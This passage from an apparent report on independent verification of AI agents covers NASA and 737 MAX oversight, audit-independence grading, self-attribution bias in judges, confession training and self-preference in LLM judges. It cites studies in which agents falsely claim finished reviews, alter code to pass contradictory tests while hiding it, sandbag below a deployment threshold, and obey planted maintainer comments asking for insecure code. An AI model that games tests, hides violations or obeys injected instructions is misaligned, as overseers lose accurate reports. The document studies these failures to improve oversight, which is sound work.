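NASA has had a permanent organisation for independent software verification since 1993. The agency traces it to the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and to the National Research Council, which later studied the shuttle's software. The programme has its own facility in West Virginia, and its engineers examine the software of NASA's most critical missions. The programme belongs to NASA's safety organisation, not to the projects it checks.

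The Challenger accident began with a failed seal in a rocket booster, and engineers had known about problems with the seals for years. The Rogers Commission found that two NASA centres had put their safety and quality offices under the organisations they were supposed to check. It recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator. In IEEE 1012's terms, the staff may have been technically independent, but they had no managerial independence.

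This is good evidence that checkers need a way to report problems without going through the people they check. It is weaker evidence for independent verification of software, because Challenger was not lost to a software fault. NASA's record since 1993 cannot settle the matter either. The programme concentrates on the most critical missions, which differ from the rest in budget, complexity and care, so we could learn little about the effect of independence by comparing the two groups' failure rates.

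### Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft but, under a long-standing arrangement, had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Selected employees whom Boeing paid and managed, called authorised representatives, judged on the FAA's behalf whether the design met the rules.

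The final report of the US House transportation committee, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function, because a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

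Most of these representatives could have counted as independent under DO-178C, since they only had to be someone other than the developer. The case shows that such independence can mean little when the checker's employer has an interest in the answer. It also supports the warning about levels. Indonesian investigators reported that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds.

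The MCAS case doesn't show that FAA engineers would have stopped the design if they had done all the work themselves. They didn't have the simulator test results, and even an independent reviewer can approve a bad design when the evidence is incomplete. Other airliners have gone through delegated certification without such disasters, so delegation alone doesn't explain the outcome. Independent checks of the code might not have helped either, because MCAS largely did what its requirements specified. Holloway and Graydon make the general point that DO-178C ensures that software meets its requirements but depends on others to get those requirements right. A leak test that correctly applies a badly written confidentiality policy would have the same weakness.

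### Grading the independence of an AI audit

The older rules ask mainly about people, teams and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is not enough for AI systems, because an auditor with no ties to the developer may still run on the developer's model or read logs that the developer can edit. They propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

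| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
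| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, if it invents records before they are sealed |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and no data path | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

Grade 2 on the evidence scale requires the operator to sign each record and give an outside witness a digest of the log, a short string that changes if anyone alters an entry. Grade 3 also requires special hardware that certifies which program produced the records. On the sharing scale, fixed code that anyone can rerun counts as grade 3 because it contains no model. If a vendor won't reveal what its system is built on, the sharing grade can't exceed 1.

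A checker's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because a single weakness is enough to produce an undeserved pass. An auditor under the developer's control can be made to approve anything, an auditor built on the same model as the system tends to miss what the system missed, and altered records can support any conclusion. Even a regulator's auditor therefore gets grade 0 if they run the audited company's model on the agent's own account of events.

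Here is the scheme applied to the mail agent under three arrangements, with the share of faults that the model of Ghanem and Al-Bander predicts the audit would find and report:

| Arrangement | Control | Sharing | Evidence | Grade | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in `policy_violation` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The company's test team has a second agent, on the same model and tools, read the mail server's log | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% to 5.9% |
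| The company hires an outside firm, which uses fixed code and another vendor's model on a log with an outside witness | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 77.3% to 90% |

The percentages are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured. Each is the chance that the auditor catches a fault times the chance that the auditor then reports it, or zero if the fault leaves no reliable record. For the second arrangement, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90% of a same-family checker's misses share a cause with the audited system's own misses. With an assumed miss rate of 10%, such a checker catches 9.9% of the faults that the audited system missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so 5.9% of those faults are both caught and reported. Other plausible values for the two assumptions give figures between 2.0% and 15.7%.

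The range's lower bound of zero doesn't depend on either assumption. It covers cases such as an employee deleting a leaked file from the log, which nobody could detect because nothing protects the log from the company's own staff. The model also leaves out anything the human team finds by itself. A tester who compares the log with the legal department's register could catch far more than 5.9% of leaks, and the company could make this comparison without hiring anyone.

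Using the lowest grade as the overall grade is simple, but it loses information. In the model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 finds at least 51.6% of each kind of fault. An outside auditor with 2 on every scale has a higher overall grade, but its minimum is only 45.8%. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the minimum ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and use the overall grade only as a summary.

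High grades don't guarantee that the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that kept digests of thousands of web pages. Its software stopped reading at about 8 MB, so for 74 addresses the digest may have covered only the start of the page. No one could have tampered with those records unnoticed, but they might still have misled a reader. A mail log that lists only the first attachment of each message would have the same fault. Every important record should therefore include whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

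Ghanem and Al-Bander report only one outside user of the scheme, the same company. It gave itself a 2 for control, but they point out that a self-assigned grade is itself a claim with a control grade of 0. The scheme is a reasonable checklist, but nobody has yet tested whether audits with higher grades find more faults.

### What independence can cost

Sion and April measured what a more independent checker finds and what it gets wrong. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services from written specifications, along with its own tests. Separate verifiers, each working in a fresh conversation, then wrote more tests. The main version of the verifier wrote its first tests before it saw the program. Some verifiers also used Claude Sonnet 5.5, and others used GPT-5.5, from a different provider. The study compared the tests using 46 faults planted in reference versions of the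 services, and it ran everything five times per service, for 15 runs in all.

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct. Its tests still missed some of the planted faults, because it had handled certain subtle cases properly without ever testing them. The independent tests caught more, but they also stopped correct programs from being released:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults found | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after a repair to the harness |
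|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, from the specification only | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, with access to the program | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, first without and then with the program | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| Other provider's model, first without and then with the program | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

Most of the wrongful blocks came from invalid tests, and the harness caused most of those. It called every test without arguments, so tests that took arguments crashed whether or not the program was correct. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. The builder provided the clue when it rejected some of the supposed failures and explained that the tests had never received their inputs.

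The repair removed many of the blocks, but the most thorough verifier still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, although only 0.7% of its tests were wrong. This could happen because a single failed test was enough to block a program under the release rule. If each of a suite's 100 tests has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about a correct program, the suite will block 63% of correct programs. When Sion and April left out every test that failed on the reference version, only two blocks remained, both from tests that required behaviour the specification left open.

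Independent verification also used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per run, on top of the builder's work. (A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.) The benefit was clear but uneven. The most thorough verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on 34. On one of the three services, the builder's tests were as good as those of the same-model verifiers.

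The verifier from the other provider is a problem for Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme. It shared less with the builder than the same-model verifier did, but it found fewer faults and did no better than the builder's own tests. The study tried only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. Still, an auditor's grade for sharing doesn't measure its competence, and a checker that shares less with the builder can be worse at finding faults.

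The study couldn't measure how often independent tests would stop a bad release, because the builder never produced a faulty program. It does show that a new grader needs testing before it can block anything. Otherwise, a company that replaces its agent's self-report with an outside judge could swap a high false pass rate for a high false alarm rate.

### Matching independence to the decision

The grade of independence should depend on what someone will do with the verdict and what happens if a pass is wrong. The table's first row comes from DO-178C, which has no requirements where a failure can't affect safety. The other rows use provisional minimums from Ghanem and Al-Bander, who describe them as placeholders until someone measures how well such audits perform.

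| Decision that the verdict supports | If a pass is wrong | Control | Sharing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version to work on next | The developers soon notice and lose some time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether to release a system that can do limited, reversible harm | The company repairs the damage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether outsiders should trust a system that can do serious harm | People who had no part in the test bear the loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
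| Whether to allow a system that can kill or do irreversible harm | No one can repair the damage | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The developers shouldn't choose the row themselves, as the 737 MAX illustrates. As in IEC 61508, a new or unusually complex system should move down a row when the choice is close. Whoever runs the test should also list the parties that would gain from a false pass and make sure none of them can change the evidence unnoticed. The list always includes the agent, and it also includes the company that built the agent if the verdict is for a customer or a regulator. An ordinary server log can therefore be good enough for an internal decision but not for an outside one.

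The mail company could use its agent's field to compare two drafts of a prompt, as long as it labels the result self-reported. Before letting its sales staff use the agent for price lists, it should have someone outside the agent's team use fixed code to compare the server log with the legal department's register. That check would have grades of 1, 3 and 1. If the company wants to sell the agent to hospitals that email patient records, it needs an outside auditor and a log that its staff can't change unnoticed, and it should publish the three grades next to the pass rate.

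## How far a system's report on its own actions can be trusted

The mail company may still use its agent's field for minor decisions, so it needs to know how reliable the field is. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' reports on their own work with independent records. Most of these studies examine whether the work was correct or complete, and fewer examine whether the agent broke a rule.

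### Agents that test their own solutions

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark with an official evaluator for every task. An agent typically writes a solution, runs some checks, fixes the errors they find and stops. The final score doesn't measure how good the checks were, because a run can fail when a check misses an error or when a fix doesn't work.

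To separate the two, Luo and colleagues scored each solution as it stood before the agent's first check. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the command that produced the first complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that command in a fresh environment and had the official evaluator score the result. The same models labelled the outcome of the agent's first round of checks as an error, no error or nothing usable.

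In one run, the agent had to complete a proof in Coq, a language in which a computer checks each step. It wrote a full proof and compiled it, but the compiler rejected it. The agent then repaired the proof and finished with a correct one. The replay stopped just before the compilation, and the evaluator found the first proof incorrect, so this counted as a wrong solution that the agent's own check had caught.

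The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases and caught 61.43% of the wrong ones. When a check showed an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65% of the time. When it showed none, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. All of these are averages over the ten models, which differed a good deal:

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught | Error reports that were right | Passed solutions that were correct | Final solution correct |
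|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 98.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 86.9% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 92.7% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its own errors than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did, but the passes it gave itself were correct more than twice as often, mainly because it made fewer errors.

The last column, however, shows that work after the first solution raised accuracy by 25.4 points on average, and by at least 14.6 points for every model. Roughly three quarters of that gain came from repairing errors that the first checks had exposed, even though the agents repaired only 49.36% of those errors. Turning off self-checking because its passes are unreliable would therefore make an agent much worse. Self-checking can also be taught. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over from three smaller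 ones once they had a complete solution, then trained the smaller models on how it checked and repaired their work. This raised the smaller models' final accuracy by 9.7 to 16.9 points.

The study measures what the checks showed, which can differ from what the agents believed. If a command printed a visibly wrong result and the agent overlooked it, the error still counted as caught under the labelling rules. The language models that did the labelling also made mistakes, each getting between 77% and 87% of the labels entirely right on 20 runs that people had reviewed.

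A compiler or a test program can show that these agents are wrong, but the mail agent has no such check. An agent reporting whether it broke the confidentiality policy by sending a file usually has only its own judgement to rely on.

### The same action in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested how ten models judge their own actions in March 2026. The models rated actions in the same turn that produced them, in the next turn, and, as a baseline, in a new conversation where the action appeared in the user's message.

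In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated the correctness of each patch on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests then established which patches worked. The experiment used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

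GPT-5 scored 0.99 at telling its own working patches from its faulty ones in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it appeared in the same turn. Given a working patch and a faulty one, it therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a fresh conversation and about 11 times in 100 in the same turn. Its ratings of faulty patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, which made the faulty patches harder to pick out.

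In another experiment, the researchers planted code comments that were made to look like notes from the code's maintainers and asked for something insecure, such as an unsafe way of running shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked the model whether to approve them, so every approval was a mistake. In one of the settings where the patch was attributed to the model itself, the model was five times as likely to approve it as in a fresh conversation.

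In a fresh conversation, telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings. The averages stayed within about half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, so a harness author can't remove it by adding "judge this as if someone else had done it" to a follow-up question.

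When Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different reasoning budgets before it rated the security of code, longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. The bias weakened in some cases, possibly because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had acted.

The experiments used short tasks and models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may differ, and the results don't show how the bias develops over a run of several hundred steps. The bias was smaller and less consistent on multiple-choice questions and essays than on code. Seven of the ten models rated essays more harshly, on average, when the conversation presented the essays as the model's own.

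### Why tests on other models' actions mislead

The bias is easy to miss in a test. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. Across the coding experiments, the bias was strongest when a model rated work it had actually produced. Models seem to recognise their own work, or at least to respond to it differently.

Suppose the mail company wants to ask its agent after each run to rate how risky the run was, from 0 to 10. To test the question, it takes 200 old transcripts from other agents, in which the leaks are already known, and inserts them into the conversation as if its own agent had acted. The ratings separate leaks from safe runs almost perfectly, and every leak gets at least a 6, so the company sets the threshold at 6. But when the agent rates its own runs, it gives some leaks a 3, and the harness passes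 them. The test measured how well the agent rates other agents' runs, while the harness depends on how well it rates its own.

The company can avoid this by testing the question on runs that its own agent has just produced, with labels taken from the server log. The test has to use the same conversation format as the harness, and the company should repeat the test when it changes the model.

Putting the evidence into a fresh conversation is simpler, and it removed self-attribution bias in the experiments. But a fresh copy of the model still shares the agent's misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge, and it may favour its own output if it has to choose between competing ones.

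A fresh conversation also doesn't help if all it contains is the agent's account of its work. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a system for settling payments between software agents, gave nine models 30 pairs of identically worded self-reports, one about sound work and the other about defective work. None of the models approved the honest reports more often than the deceptive ones, which was inevitable because the wording was the same. The pairs are still useful for interpreting judges. Some models seemed vigilant because they rejected every defective case, but they had rejected the sound work too.

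### What agents leave out of their final reports

Many harnesses read the agent's closing message, which the agent writes without being asked whether it did anything wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service's code. They counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by that generous standard, 67.9% of 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap.

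Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. The researchers made the five scenarios demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of those sessions. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. One agent said its change would create the missing tables in a database. The agent had made the change, but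 the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user found out by restarting the server.

Agents often have the information that their reports leave out. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), seven models wrote small programs to a specification that one of the five supplied tests contradicted, so a program that followed the specification had to fail that test. Five of the models cheated in 467 of 600 runs, usually by changing the program to satisfy the bad test. Two judge models agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of those runs, but had explained it clearly in its report in only 30%. Some reports called the change a "calibration expectation" or a "compatibility value" without saying that it broke the specification.

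The models differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never explained the conflict clearly. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs and explained the conflict in 70 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of their 240 runs and reported the bad test in 238. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agents to follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs. The added sentence both established which instruction took priority and made an honest report acceptable, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers designed most of them after seeing the main results.

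A similar pattern appears in Lee and colleagues' workplace simulations, where the agent had usually written down the rule before breaking it. The six models with the highest violation rates disclosed the violation in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 sampled reports, while each of the other six disclosed it in most of theirs. A buyer who compared these models by the violations they reported would miss the largest share of violations in the models that committed the most.

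### Training models to confess

If agents can often identify what they did wrong, developers may be able to train them to report it. This is the best case for self-reports, and the fullest account of it is OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which describes an experiment with a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking.

After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, including unstated ones, and says whether it met each of them. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

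Ordinary training uses a single reward for correctness, style, helpfulness and honesty, so a convincing false answer can score better than an honest admission of failure.

The reward model that grades confessions can also be fooled, so the method needs a reason for the model to confess honestly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is the easier way to earn the confession reward. If the model can solve a programming task with probability 10%, or cheat with a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating has the higher expected reward. When the model then writes its confession, the reward model accepts a false denial with probability *d* and an honest admission with probability *h*, so honesty has the higher expected reward whenever *h* > *d*. Even if *d* is as high as 50%, *h* can easily be higher, because the model can point to the exact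 line where it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching the whole answer for hidden ones.

OpenAI used a deliberately weak judge to test whether a model would report its own failures accurately. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of the faulty letters. An equally weak judge scored the model's confessions, in which it reported on its own work, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

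OpenAI reports that the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases across a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. A harness author needs the false pass rate, which is the share of violations that the model didn't confess. That rate would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in only a tenth.

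According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. This eases the concern about deception, but self-reports can still miss honest errors. For example, a mail agent that hasn't identified a file as confidential won't report sending it as a violation.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, and most of those confessions correctly reported no misbehaviour. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure.

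Results seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. In this test, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Its confessions therefore left out the motive, which is the main thing a self-report could add to a server log.

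They also gave confessions to a separate monitor meant to detect whether a hint or a bias had influenced a model. In many of these tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to confessions, since being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily a violation. But it does illustrate that a model may answer the questions it gets honestly and still not mention a problem nobody asked about, a limit that Barak and colleagues acknowledge.

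When a model confesses, it is also judging its own previous turn, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own previous turns leniently. Barak and colleagues suggest that confessing about its own work may also give the model an advantage, because it can draw on internal states left over from producing the answer. They leave open whether models report more accurately on their own work than on another model's. Training could outweigh the bias toward leniency, but the published results don't show whether it does.

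*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to separate honest reporting from the model's main work by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off during that work. Training for honesty then can't change how the model behaves on the task, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers.

OpenAI calls confessions a proof of concept and used relatively little computation to train models to produce them. A company also can't assume that a commercial model's ordinary reports are honest just because its developer has worked on honesty. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier tried to stop false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

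### Why an admission is worth more than a pass

A report is strong evidence if the agent writes it much more often when it is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two rates is called the likelihood ratio. In the imaginary mail test, an admission of a leak was 20 times as likely in a run with a leak as in a safe run, but a claimed pass was only 1.6 times as likely in a safe run as in a run with a leak.

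| Report | Mail agent's field | First check in the terminal study |
|---|---|---|
| Admits a problem | 40% against 2%, ratio 20 | 61% against about 10%, ratio about 6 |
| Reports no problem | 98% against 60%, ratio 1.6 | 90% against about 38%, ratio about 2.4 |

Multiplying the odds before reading a report by this ratio gives the odds after reading it. Before reading the field, the odds of a leak were 1 to 9, or 10%. An admission raises them to 20 to 9, or 69%. A claimed pass raises the chance that the run was safe from 90% to just under 94%. That figure is higher than 69% only because most runs were safe anyway, and the pass itself added less than four percentage points.

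The figures from Luo and colleagues support the same asymmetry with real data, though in a less extreme form. The evidence from closing reports is more one-sided, because Smyth and colleagues looked for admissions only in incomplete reviews, and Ozer and Nti analysed disclosure only in runs with cheating. Their results show that agents often fail to admit a problem, but they don't show how often agents admit to problems that didn't happen.

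The two reports also differ in scope. "I sent the price list to the supplier" describes one event, and a script can look for that message in the log. "I sent nothing confidential" covers every message and attachment in the run, so confirming it requires the full check the company had hoped to avoid.

### Systems with a reason to misreport

So far, the argument assumes that agents rarely report violations they didn't commit. This is reasonable when a pass brings release or a higher reward, because the agent has no reason to invent one. But the same incentive may stop it from admitting real violations. If the mail agent wrote `false` in every run with a leak, a pass would have a ratio of about 1, and the field would be useless as evidence of safety. An admission would still be worth following up, but the company would see few.

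An agent can also falsely report violations. Its training may have rewarded admissions too generously, or it may have learned that passing a test leads to a harder task. An outsider could try to discredit the product by emailing the agent hidden instructions to report a violation. An agent could also hide one serious leak by reporting it among so many trivial or invented ones that reviewers stop reading.

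Some models make false confessions without any such motive. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four of these traits 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. There were only 40 questions per trait, and admitting to a general tendency isn't the same as admitting to a particular act. But if the mail agent falsely confessed in 20% of safe runs and still admitted 40% of its leaks, an admission would be only 2 times as likely after a leak as after a safe run, down from 20 times, and a `true` would be about as weak evidence as a `false`.

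A true admission can also mislead if it is incomplete. An agent that sent out both a price list and a merger plan might mention only the price list. The company could rightly fail the run based on that admission, but it still wouldn't know everything that had leaked.

The asymmetry therefore holds up better against an agent that hides violations than against one that invents them. In both cases an admission is easier to check than a denial, so the harness should require the agent to name the message, the recipient and the file. If the log shows that message, the run fails on that evidence, whatever the agent's motive for confessing. If a complete log shows no such message, the company should count the confession as false. If the log is missing, an unconfirmed admission can still be a reason to withhold a pass, because a self-report may be grounds for failing a run but should never be grounds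 for passing one. The company should ask for the confession in neutral words and test the question on runs it knows were safe, because an admission is valuable only if false alarms are rare, and the 2% rate has to be measured for each model.

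## Using the same model, or a related one, as a separate judge

A self-report should never be grounds for a pass, so the mail company still needs another way to grade the runs in which its agent admits nothing. The cheapest option is to have a fresh copy of the agent's model, or a sibling from the same developer, read the evidence in a new conversation. This removes self-attribution bias, but the judge may still favour its own model's outputs, a bias called self-preference.

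*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that models favour their own text through three earlier studies. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described this bias in 2023 and called it self-enhancement. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, which is that judges prefer text they can easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own text easily.

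### When a judge is right to prefer its own answers

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own when it acts as the judge. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons is biased toward itself if its answers deserve to win half the time, but it underrates them if they deserve to win 80% of the time.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths solution and only one of the two solutions was right, its own was right 96.6% of the time. But it also preferred its own in 86% of the cases where only the other solution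 was right.

Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. The 96.6% measures how reliable the judge is when it sides with itself, while the 86% resembles a false pass rate. A harness author who saw only the 96.6% would think the judge was nearly perfect.

The 86% isn't necessarily favouritism, though. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse. The measure of favouritism is then

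Δ = *s*(judge's own answer) − *s*(other model's answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the reference. A judge that is merely confused should give both inferior answers about the same probability, so Δ should be near zero.

| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own inferior answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
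| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from a rerun of the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues. With the control, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports two main figures, 89.6% and 51%, that are easy to misread. The body of the paper explains the first most clearly, as the average share of the measured self-preference that the control accounted for, leaving 10.4%. This matches the simple average of the reductions in 50 of the 54 listed experiments, excluding the four on news summaries. The lay summary instead presents 89.6% as the share of reported cases without real self-preference, and the abstract attaches it to the results that survived the control. The 51% is roughly the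 share of experiments in which the preference was still statistically significant.

An individual judge's bias can exceed the remaining 10.4%. Some judges graded their own outputs more harshly than others', so their reductions exceeded 100% and offset the results of judges with a real preference for their own outputs. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, kept more than a third of its measured preference on factual questions.

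The control subtracts the judge's general confusion to test whether authorship affects its vote, but the mail company needs a judge that catches leaks. A judge that passes leaks because it misapplies the policy is no more useful than one that passes them out of favouritism, and a copy of the agent's model is likely to be confused by the same cases as the agent. To choose a judge, the company has to compare how different judges grade the same output.

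### The same answer in front of different judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with four families of open models. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment measured favouritism towards other models in the judge's family.

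The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers can reflect the strength of those answers as well as bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.4 points less than the others. Because Qwen also wrote the strongest answers in the experiment and Yi the weakest, these gaps don't show on their own that Qwen is heavily biased and Yi is fair. Across the four families, the gap correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

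Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The lift for a model family is the average support its own judge gives to its answers, minus the average support the other three judges give to those same answers.

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three | Lift, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
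| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Yi was as biased as Qwen. The same-family effect also remained after controlling for which answer human readers preferred, in 248 comparisons where two readers had agreed. But it was small compared with the judges' other faults. For example, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. This order problem doesn't apply to judges that grade one run at a time.

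In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

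This shows that judges rank their own answers differently than outsiders do, but not whose ranking is right. Doctors had not finished rating the answers, so the study could not rule out that a judge sometimes had good reason to rank its own answer higher.

The study also shows that a model can rank its own answers higher than other judges do while scoring them lower. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Ansari and colleagues prefer ranks because some judges score everything strictly and others generously. But a safety test with a pass mark depends on scores, so a strict judge could fail more of its own model's runs than a lenient outside judge would, even while preferring them to a rival's.

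### Pass-or-fail criteria

Safety graders usually judge one run against a written rule, without comparing it to another response. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied this format in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using twelve models that each wrote responses and judged the responses of all twelve. The judge read one response and one criterion at a time, then returned true or false.

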